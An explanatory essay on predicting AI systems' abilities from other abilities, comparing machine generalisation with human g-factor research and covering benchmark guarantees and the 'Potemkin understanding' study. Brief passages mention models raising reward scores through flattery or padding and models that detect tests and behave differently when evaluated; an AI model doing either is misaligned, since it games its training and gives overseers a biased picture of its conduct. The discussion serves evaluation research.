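# Comparing human and machine generalisation: can we predict what an AI system will know or do from its other abilities?

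## What is being predicted, and from what?

Generalisation is what a learner does with cases that differ from those it learned from. A child who has practised adding two-digit numbers can usually add three-digit ones without further lessons. A spam filter trained on last year's mail sorts this year's mail with some success. Psychologists study generalisation in people, computer scientists study it in machines, and both now face a practical problem with large language models. These programs are trained on enormous amounts of text, and they write, answer questions and carry out work on a computer. Nobody can test one on everything its users will ask of it, so people have to guess how it will do on the rest from the successes and failures they have seen.

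We often predict what a person can do from their other abilities. For example, someone who solves hard physics problems can almost certainly do arithmetic. These predictions are usually right because human abilities are correlated. They are less reliable for an AI system, which may have reached its answers by rules that no person would learn. Its abilities are also often jagged, meaning that it does well on hard tests but fails at some tasks that look easy.

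### The system's generalisation and the observer's

Generalisation here refers to two different inferences. The system infers from its training data to new cases, and an observer infers from the performance they have seen to the performance they have not. A model generalises when it multiplies two numbers that never appeared together in its training. A teacher generalises about the model when they watch it get twenty products right and conclude that it will get the next one right, or that it can also divide. Either inference can succeed while the other fails. The model may have a good method for multiplication, but the teacher assumes it can't multiply after seeing it struggle with a word puzzle. Or the model may have stored those twenty products without learning a method, and the teacher still expects it to multiply other numbers correctly.

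*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) uses "generalisation" for three things: the process of building a general rule from examples, the product of that process (the rule itself), and the operator (the rule applied to new data). An observer sees only the operator, through the system's answers. To predict how the system will answer an unfamiliar question, the observer needs some idea of the rule, and usually assumes it is like the one a person would have. Ilievski and colleagues think this is a poor assumption. In their view, people tend to form sparse concepts that they can recombine and apply in new domains, while statistical learning produces patterns and probability distributions, so the two extend differently to new cases. This is a broad contrast from a perspective paper, but if it holds even in part, an observer's generalisations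 about a system will be only as good as their knowledge of how the system itself generalises.

### Why examples never settle the rule

The sequence 2, 4, 8 fits more than one rule. If the rule is doubling, the next number is 16, but if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6, the next number is 14. The formulas for the nth term are 2ⁿ and n² − n + 2, and both give the same first three terms, so those terms can't show which rule is right. A fourth term would rule out at least one of the two, but infinitely many other rules would still fit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1954 that any record of the past contains several patterns, which lead to different predictions about what comes next.

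So a learner that gives any answer must rely on something that was not in the examples. This is its inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some rules to others when several fit equally well. People have one too, and most would say 16, probably because they have often seen numbers double.

The best-known formal result in this area is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. According to the theorem, if we average over every possible learning problem with equal weight, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other, or better than tossing a coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of guessing on each of three mornings whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing, among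 them "always say tasty", "same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday". Whatever a method guesses on a given morning, the guess is wrong in half of the histories still possible. Every method therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so its average error rate is one half.

The result depends on weighting the eight histories equally, which assumes that yesterday's oatmeal carries no information about today's. It therefore doesn't show that all learning methods are equally good, or that machine learning works by luck. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that learning is impossible in such a world, and they see no reason to grant Wolpert the assumption. Wolpert never denied that some methods do better in practice. His later restatement, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*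 (2020), expresses a method's performance as an inner product, which is roughly a measure of how well the method matches the problems that actually arise.

A weaker claim still holds without equal weighting. For any method that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. So no learner is universal, and every such method needs a bias.

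Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that neural networks do well on many unrelated problems because they are biased towards simplicity, and real data tends to be simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Nearly all possible datasets are too random to compress, whereas real ones compress well. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, gave far higher probability to number sequences that come from short formulas, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained networks with random weights showed the same bias. Networks designed for photographs also coped with tables of airline delays that the researchers had rearranged into images.

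This explains a good deal about why machine learning succeeds. It helps an observer much less with a particular question, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount. That hardly matters for a large dataset, but when the data are only three numbers, it can lead two learners that both favour simplicity to predict different fourth terms.

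### How a language model comes by its rules

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors, and nobody writes the resulting rules by hand.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network reads text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports training the flagship of a recent family of open-source models on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Pretraining supplies most of what the model knows, but the resulting "base model" only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

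Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this phase, describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which pair instructions with good responses, and so begins to answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers people preferred, often as estimated by a second network, and a model can raise that network's score through flattery or padding. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from a program that checks whether the final answer matches or the code passes its tests. Because this program checks only the outcome, an odd route to the right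 number gets the same reward as the textbook method.

A model can also learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. If a user gives it three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it will usually pick up the pattern. A user who types 2, 4, 8 and asks for the next number is relying on the same ability, and the model's answer depends on a bias that all the earlier stages helped to form.

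Each training stage can also have effects that are hard to predict from its examples. The *K2-Horizon* developers got a better coding model by starting from one already trained on mathematics. They also found that extensive training on long tasks made their small models prone to repetitive loops, and they added a short stage to correct this.

### What a held-out test guarantees

The observer's standard tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to score AI systems. Each question or problem in it is called an instance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern practice to DARPA, the American military research agency. In the late 1980s, after years of grand promises from AI researchers, the agency began to judge projects on data that the builders had not seen.

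A test score, like an opinion poll, uses a sample to estimate a result for a whole population. The score will be close to what the system would get on the whole population of questions if the test questions played no part in building the system, each is an independent random draw from that one fixed population, and there are enough of them. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, on which this result relies, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the score on a 1,000-question test is off by more than about 4.3 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, that margin falls to about 1.4 points.

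Because the test questions are drawn at random, this guarantee holds even if the observer knows nothing about how the system works, and however alien the system's rules are. But it covers only more questions of the same kind. Suppose a test draws its questions from the first three positions of our sequence. The doubling rule and its rival both score 100 per cent, however many questions we add. Asking about the fourth position introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets later. Ilievski and colleagues note that no general guarantee exists for shifted cases, so the observer has to know something about the rule to predict them.

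Real tests often break the conditions. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones, and they attribute the gap to test questions leaking into its training data. Small changes in the data can also lower scores. In 2019, a team led by Benjamin Recht rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original method for collecting images. Existing models did 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures. The team put the drop down to subtle differences in how the images were gathered. Overuse of the old test would be expected to make newer models drop more than older ones, but they dropped less. The models' ranking barely changed, so Freiesleben and Zezulka accept ImageNet as evidence about which model is better at classifying images, but they are much more cautious about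 how well any model will do elsewhere.

The shift from testing to use is larger for general-purpose systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards.

To predict performance beyond the tested population, researchers need more than a score. They usually turn to an ability, a property of the system that is meant to explain its success across many tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares this to high jumping. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85 per cent of all attempts tells us little unless we know where the bar was, but knowing that the athlete can clear two metres tells us what to expect at any height. *Beyond the high score* (2025) argues that an ability should stay the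 same whatever tasks are in the test. A score changes with the tasks, yet researchers often report scores as if they were abilities, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises.

The high jumper is an easy case for prediction because the bars have the same order of difficulty for everyone, and anyone who can clear a high bar can clear a lower one. Inferring that a system can do arithmetic because it can do physics assumes a similar order. Whether tasks get harder for machines in the same order as they do for people is an open empirical question.

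### Four things one might want to predict

"Predicting an AI system" can mean several things, some harder than others. The easiest is predicting its average score on a new test, because surprises on single questions largely cancel out and a rough sense of how strong the system is may be enough.

Success on one instance is harder to predict. *PIE* (2025), a paper on estimating the quality of individual outputs, distinguishes forecasting a system's score on a whole dataset from forecasting, before the system answers, whether it will get a given question right. If a system gets 85 per cent of questions right, a forecast that gives every question an 85 per cent chance of success matches the average exactly but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

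Predicting which facts a system knows is usually harder than predicting whether it can apply a rule. A system that can add 47 and 38 can probably add 48 and 37, because the same rule gives both answers. No rule gives both the capital of France and the capital of Burkina Faso, so knowing one isn't the same kind of evidence about the other. Ilievski and colleagues treat memorising as the right way for a machine to learn facts, with the drawback that some facts expire, such as who is president of the United States. To predict what a model knows, an observer would want to see its training data, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' openness about that data is limited and inconsistent. Anyone would expect a model to know the capital of France, but it is harder to predict whether it knows facts that few people wrote down.

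The hardest thing to predict is conduct, meaning what a system will do when it is able to do several things. An exam shows what a system can do but not what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses how well past behaviour can predict an AI's choices in a changed environment. It assumes that the AI acts on some internal model of its surroundings, and considers every internal model that fits the behaviour seen so far. The AI is "weakly predictable" if at least one choice is ruled out by all of these models, and "strongly predictable" if all but one are. Weak predictability is useful when the excluded choice is the dangerous one. But if two internal models fit the observed behaviour and lead to different actions, the observer cannot tell which action the AI will take, and more observations of the same kind will not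 help.

The held-out guarantee may also fail for conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test behaviour is a sample from the wrong population, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

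## Why does one human ability tell us so much about another?

Pupils who do well in one school subject usually do well in the others. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman measured this tendency in 22 boys at a preparatory school. He recorded their class rank in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical ability, and how finely they could tell two notes apart. For each pair of these six measures he calculated the correlation, r, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. The fifteen correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.83, with the highest between classics and French. Mathematics and telling notes apart correlated at 0.45.

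Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Twenty-two boys are a tiny sample, but much larger samples show the same pattern, usually with lower correlations. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019), which draws on a large British health study, about 15,000 people had complete results on four tests, and the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports on 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations were positive.

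When every correlation is positive, a single statistical dimension, called the general factor or g, can account for much of the variation in the scores. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The figure was almost half in Warne and Burningham's survey of non-Western samples, as described in the magazine *The Psychologist*. The choice of tests matters surprisingly little. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) notes that if the same people take two different sets of varied tests, the two general factors correlate highly.

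The rest of the variance has a structure too. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* (2017) summarises John Carroll's 1993 synthesis of hundreds of datasets. Carroll put the general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) reproduces his later analysis of 46 tests taken by 1,618 teenagers, in which he found one large general factor and nine smaller ones.

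### What a correlation buys

To guess someone's score on one test from their score on another, we first express both scores as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The best guess for the unknown score is then r times the known one, where r is the correlation between the two tests. The errors in these guesses have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), compared with 1 if we knew nothing about the person.

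The table shows how this applies to someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the first test, which puts them in roughly the top 2 per cent. The figures in the last column depend on scores following a bell curve.

| Correlation | Best guess for the second test | Remaining spread | Chance of a below-average second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 23% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 12% |
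| 0.83 | 1.66 | 0.56 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.44 | under 0.01% |

The prediction is quite weak at the correlations usual between single tests. A correlation of 0.5 narrows the spread of likely scores on the other test by only 13 per cent, and about one in eight of these very high scorers will be below average on it. Spearman noted that the best musician among the boys at the school was far from the top in other subjects. Spearman saw no conflict with the theory, because a correlation is a tendency that allows exceptions, and we can calculate in advance how many to expect.

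Combining tests greatly strengthens the correlation between abilities, because the quirks of each test partly cancel out. At a village school, Spearman had three gradings of the children's intelligence and three of their senses. On average, a single grading of intelligence correlated with a single grading of the senses at 0.38. When he pooled each set of three, the correlation rose to 0.66.

We are much more confident that a good physicist can do arithmetic than correlations between abilities would justify. One reason is that nearly every adult who went to school can add, so we could have guessed this without knowing that the person was a physicist. Correlations don't capture such shared abilities because they describe only how people differ. Another reason is that physics problems contain arithmetic, so someone who works out the speed of a falling stone has already shown that they can multiply.

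### Why the scores correlate

Spearman's explanation was that one general function, g, affects every score, though it matters more in classics than in music. If so, the correlation between two tests should be the product of their separate correlations with g. For example, tests that correlate 0.8 and 0.6 with g should correlate 0.48 with each other. We can check this roughly against the schoolboys' scores. Classics should correlate more strongly than French with each of the other four subjects, and by the same factor each time. The actual factors are fairly close, ranging from 1.02 to 1.16.

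The theory also implies that g is an actual property of the mind or brain. Researchers have suggested mental speed, brain size and working memory, which is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. But *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) points out that a century of research has brought no consensus on what g is.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without a general ability. He imagined the mind as a large collection of small elements, or "bonds", with each test using some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent bonds, and two tests each use 50 chosen at random. They will share about 25, so half of what determines one score also determines the other, and the correlation will be about 0.5. In general, the correlation will be √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of the bonds that the two tests use.

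Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that this is Spearman's theory in different words. The square root of p corresponds exactly to a test's correlation with g, and a bond that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary agree in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, but they think the models give radically different pictures of how the brain works. Choosing between them therefore takes evidence beyond the correlations. If tests correlate because they share bonds, similar tests should correlate most, but repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate highly. Critics also argue that damage to a shared pool of bonds should weaken abilities generally, whereas some brain injuries have very specific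 effects.

A third possibility is that abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A child with a better memory picks up better strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), call this mutualism and borrow their equations from ecology, where biologists use them for species that benefit each other. Each ability grows quickly, then levels off. Its final level is its own natural limit plus a small share of the level of every other ability:

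xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is its limit, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew all the limits independently. The final abilities were uncorrelated when every M was zero. Raising every M to 0.05 produced correlations close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well, because a high limit for any ability slightly raised the final levels of all the others. Two simulated people could therefore have the same overall level for different reasons, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of a gift for language.

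Mutualism predicts that people who are ahead in one ability will go on to improve faster in another, which a simple common cause does not predict. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) with 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom they measured twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and the better reasoners gained more vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. These studies followed people without intervening, so an unmeasured influence could still explain the results, but they are better evidence for mutualism than more correlations between abilities would be.

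Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they argue that different tests draw on overlapping processes, but they also say what kinds of process overlap. Many different tests require several processes of attention, while fewer require verbal, spatial and other processes. No single process is needed for every test. Another spatial process can make up for a weak one, but a good vocabulary cannot. Suppose a puzzle has a spatial part that someone would manage nine times in ten and an attention part that they would manage half the time. Their chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, and perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 50 per cent. Weak attention therefore limits performance on many tests at once. The theory predicts that the tests most dependent on attention will correlate most strongly with g, and it accounts for the strong link between g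 and working memory. However, Conway and colleagues concede that they have not yet specified what the attention processes are.

*Network Models* allows that these explanations may all be partly right. They lead to similar predictions for an ordinary person but different ones for an unusual mind. If abilities correlate because they overlap, skill at physics predicts skill at arithmetic only in a mind that uses some of the same processes for both. If they correlate because they help each other grow, the prediction depends on how they grew. In either case, the correlation describes a population of people, so a general factor among AI models would need its own explanation.

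### Schools, bodies and short memories

Some causes of the positive manifold are more obvious. A child who is often ill or goes to a bad school tends to do worse in every subject. People also have similar brains and grow up among other people, which makes many combinations of abilities very rare, such as an adult being able to discuss philosophy but not follow simple directions.

Schools also teach skills in a fixed order. Pupils learn addition before algebra and algebra before mechanics, so someone who never learned to add is unlikely to reach the physics exam. Van der Maas and colleagues discuss a version of their model in which, similarly, a later ability starts to grow only after an earlier one has reached a certain level.

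Spearman saw that the curriculum affected how strongly marks in different subjects correlated. The correlations were weaker at Columbia University than among the preparatory schoolboys, and Spearman thought this was because students choose the subjects that serve their purposes and divide their effort accordingly. He believed the natural correlations could be found only where pupils compete on fairly equal terms in every subject.

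People also forget things. A student can't memorise the answers to ten thousand physics problems, and learning a method is easier, so a correct answer to a problem that is new to them is good evidence that they know the method. A correct answer would be much weaker evidence from someone with an enormous memory who had seen most of the problems before.

### Why people make the same guesses

People share many inductive biases, so we can often predict not only how well they will do but also which answer they will give, even when the facts allow more than one.

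The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation in 1987. When a learner finds that something has a particular consequence, such as a berry tasting good, they expect similar things to have it too. This expectation falls roughly exponentially with distance, meaning how different a thing is from the original. If it halves one step away from the berry, it falls to a quarter after two steps and an eighth after three. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain where the law comes from. The learner assumes that the berry belongs to some region of good things but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. Nearly every region that could contain the berry also contains very similar berries, but only the largest contain very different ones.

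Researchers work out the psychological distances in Shepard's law from how similar the learner finds things. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees also follow the law when they search near a landmark. But colours that are far apart for one animal may be identical to another, so two learners can both obey the law and still generalise quite differently. We can predict other people's guesses partly because the same things seem similar to them and to us.

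In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Joshua Tenenbaum extended this approach to learning from several examples, using a number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few random numbers that it accepts, then judges which others it would accept. After seeing only the number 16, the eight players were unsure about most numbers, but thought 8 was slightly more likely to be accepted than 9, and 17 slightly more likely than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted only the powers of two.

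All four examples are also even numbers, so they don't prove this. Tenenbaum's explanation uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the examples is proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was beforehand) times the probability of getting those examples if it is true. If the program picks examples at random from a set of size |h|, each one has probability 1/|h|, and n examples have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ. Among the sets that contain all the examples, smaller ones therefore give the examples a higher probability. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

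The numbers from 2 to 100 include six powers of two and fifty even numbers. A random pick is 16 with probability 1/6 if the rule is "powers of two" and 1/50 if it is "even numbers", so a single example favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. This matches the intuition that four random even numbers would all be powers of two only by a remarkable coincidence.

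But the size principle alone can't explain people's guesses. Consider the rule "powers of two except 4 and 32". It contains only the four numbers that the player has seen, so the size principle gives it more weight than "powers of two", by a factor of (6/4)⁴, or about 5. Nobody guesses it, because people find it absurd from the start, or in Bayesian terms give it a very low prior. Tenenbaum's model leaves it out, since its 5,083 hypotheses include only familiar properties, such as being odd, square or a multiple of ten, and unbroken ranges of numbers. The arithmetic of the size principle would be the same for any learner, but people agree with one another because they also have similar priors.

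People also adapt their hypotheses to the situation in similar ways. Given 60, 30 and 50 as numbers that fit a mathematical rule, most of us would expect 80 to fit better than 47. If the same numbers were hormone levels in healthy patients, 47 would seem more likely than 80 to be a healthy level.

The model matched the players' average judgements closely, with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The experiment was small, though, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses partly from earlier studies of which numbers people find similar. The model therefore shows how shared biases would produce people's guesses, but it doesn't explain how people came to have those biases.

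### Thoughts that come together

Some philosophers have made the stronger claim that certain abilities are only found together. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that we don't find people who understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity, and explained it by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts, so a person who can put the parts together one way can also put them together the other way. By contrast, someone who has memorised a phrasebook may know how to ask for the station without being able to ask for anything else.

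Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as a theory of the mind. They accepted that someone could build a systematic network, but thought it would be just as easy to build one that handled the first sentence and not the second. If so, the design doesn't explain why people are always systematic.

Gareth Evans had proposed a related principle, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that Anna is tall, and they know what it is to be hungry, then they must be able to think that Anna is hungry. Evans meant this as a condition on having thoughts at all. A creature that could never think anything else about Anna wouldn't count as thinking that Anna is tall, even if it said the words "Anna is tall".

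This limits how useful Evans's principle is for prediction. We need some evidence that a speaker can have the related thoughts before we credit them with the first one, so we can't deduce the related thoughts from one correct sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn's version does support predictions, but only about minds we already have reason to think are built from reusable parts. Both principles are about which thoughts someone can have, not whether they get things right. For example, a child can understand the question "what is seven times eight?" and still give the wrong answer, such as 54.

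### Where the inference fails for people

Brain injuries can separate abilities that normally go together. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe language damage who could not reliably tell apart sentences that differed only in who did what to whom. All three could still do arithmetic, including sums with brackets, and they could tell that subtracting 5 from 10 is not the same as subtracting 10 from 5. So they could still use order in arithmetic after losing the ability to use it in sentences. Savants are another exception, since some people with low scores on intelligence tests can name the day of the week for almost any date in the past century, which most mathematicians can't do without working it out.

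Practice can have a similar effect in healthy people. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 on a student who practised remembering strings of digits for more than 230 hours. At first he could repeat about seven digits, which is normal, and by the end he could repeat 79. But he could still repeat only about six letters. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, which doesn't work for letters. After the training, his digit score was no longer reasonable evidence about his memory in general.

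Commercial memory-training programmes have the same problem. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved on tasks like the ones they had practised, but there was no convincing evidence that they improved at reasoning, reading or arithmetic. So a high correlation between two scores doesn't guarantee that raising one will raise the other. Such correlations are measured mostly in people who have not trained for the test, and they may not hold for those who have.

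In physics, for example, the Force Concept Inventory, published in 1992 by David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer, tests students on everyday motion with multiple-choice questions that require no calculation. One question asks about a collision between a heavy truck and a small car. By Newton's third law, they exert equal forces on each other, but many students who can recite the law answer that the truck exerts more. Eric Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, found that students who did well on standard problems often struggled with conceptual questions about the same material. They did well on the standard problems because they had learned which formula to use for each kind.

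Ordinary teaching did little to fix this. Richard Hake's 1998 survey covered 62 physics courses. In the 14 taught by traditional lectures, students made on average only 23 per cent of the possible improvement. At that rate, a class that began with 40 per cent of the answers right would finish with about 54 per cent.

So even people who can solve hard problems may not understand the easier ideas behind them. But teachers can predict a good deal about how students will go wrong. Hestenes and colleagues wrote the inventory's wrong answers to match beliefs that students commonly hold, such as that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. The test can be short because its designers knew which mistakes people tend to make.

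## Does passing a human test show that a machine understands?

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of candidates. AI developers have also given their models school exams, medical licensing questions and mathematics competitions. These exams cover only a tiny part of each subject. We trust them as tests of people because examiners, like the designers of the Force Concept Inventory, know which mistakes people tend to make and can write questions that expose them.

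Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that human exams can test a language model's understanding only if the model misunderstands things in the ways that people do. They looked for misunderstandings that no person would have, and reported finding a great many.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

The argument is about concepts, which Mancoridis and colleagues define as sets of rules that sort examples. "Haiku" is a concept because rules determine which poems are haikus. The year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is a fact rather than a concept because no rule extends it to other cases.

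Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f from X to {0, 1} that assigns 1 to the texts that are valid examples under that interpretation and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people form, and F_l is the set that language models form.

There are more than a million ways to divide just 20 poems into haikus and others, and each is a possible interpretation of "haiku", but people form very few of these. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen poem is enough to reveal it. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that rules out every wrong interpretation in F_h. In symbols, it is a minimal set S such that if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then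 f = f*.

For example, suppose a haiku is any three-line poem of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people misunderstand it in only three ways. The table shows which of four poems would count as haiku under each interpretation.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about a frog | 5-8-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about a tax return | 6-7-5, about snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |
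| Person who expects 5-8-5 | invalid | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Person who accepts any three lines | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| Person who expects 5-7-5 and a nature theme | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| Model that counts only the middle line | valid | invalid | valid | valid |

The 5-8-5 poem and the tax-return poem together form a keystone set. Anyone who expects 5-8-5 or accepts any three lines will misjudge the first, and anyone who thinks the poem must be about nature will misjudge the second. A person who judges both correctly must have the right rule. The model also judges both correctly, but it accepts the poem about snow, which has six syllables in its first line.

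Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has potemkin understanding when it answers every keystone question correctly but still has the wrong interpretation of the concept. Each example it gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from the sham villages that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin put up to impress Catherine the Great.

So a keystone set is a valid test for models if every interpretation in F_l is also in F_h. If models can form other interpretations, a pass no longer guarantees that they have the right one. An examiner could add the snow poem to catch this model, but a model that ignored only the last line would judge all four poems correctly and still accept a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 9 syllables. Without some limit on the rules a model might have learned, the examiner would have to test every example to be sure it had learned the right one.

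The held-out guarantee still holds, because it covers only more questions from the same source. The doubt is whether the model can also apply the subject outside the exam, which is usually what we want to know. The logic is hard to dispute, but it is much less clear whether real models have such interpretations and whether the questions we ask them are keystones.

### Explaining a concept and using it

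GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. It also stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but it couldn't name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, which could be any length between 5 and 9.

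To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory, and eleven psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave in 211 of 224 attempts (94.2 per cent).

The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In the classification task, they judged whether an example fit the concept. In the generation task, they produced an example that met extra conditions, such as including the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

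For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure isn't a plain error rate. Coin tosses would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the errors to make 1 mean "no better than chance". The models actually got about 27 per cent of the classifications wrong. The doubling makes it easy to overestimate the failures, but it applies only to classification. The other two figures are plain error rates, since nobody can produce a haiku by tossing a coin, and halving them as well would make the models look twice as good as they were. (The conference version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the rates it gives for the seven models average 0.55.)

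Individual results also differed widely from the averages. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed about a fifth of them. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases, which doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that potemkins are ubiquitous. These results rest on at most eleven responses per model, so they are very rough. Still, an observer who knew only that a model could define a concept would have had a poor idea of how well the model could use it.

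### Does the model agree with itself?

A model that misuses a concept may represent it in a consistent but mistaken way, or in several conflicting ways. Mistakes of the first kind are easier to predict, because an observer can learn to expect them.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by asking nine models for true and false examples of each concept, 2,880 in all. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was a true instance. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as 0.22 because it doubles the rate of disagreement, as it does for classification. The rate of contradiction was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and about 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason at length before they answer.

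But DeepSeek-R1 also failed about half of the editing tasks, so its consistency did not mean that it could use the concepts. Its understanding of them may have been stable but wrong, or it may have chosen easy examples when it could use its own.

Another procedure needs no human graders after the first step. It starts with a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers dozens of academic subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes and answers five more questions on the same concept, then writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model grades all these answers without being told where they came from. The researchers count a potemkin whenever it rejects an answer meant to be right or accepts one meant to be wrong. This happened in about 31 per cent of grades, which the researchers double and report as a rate of 0.62.

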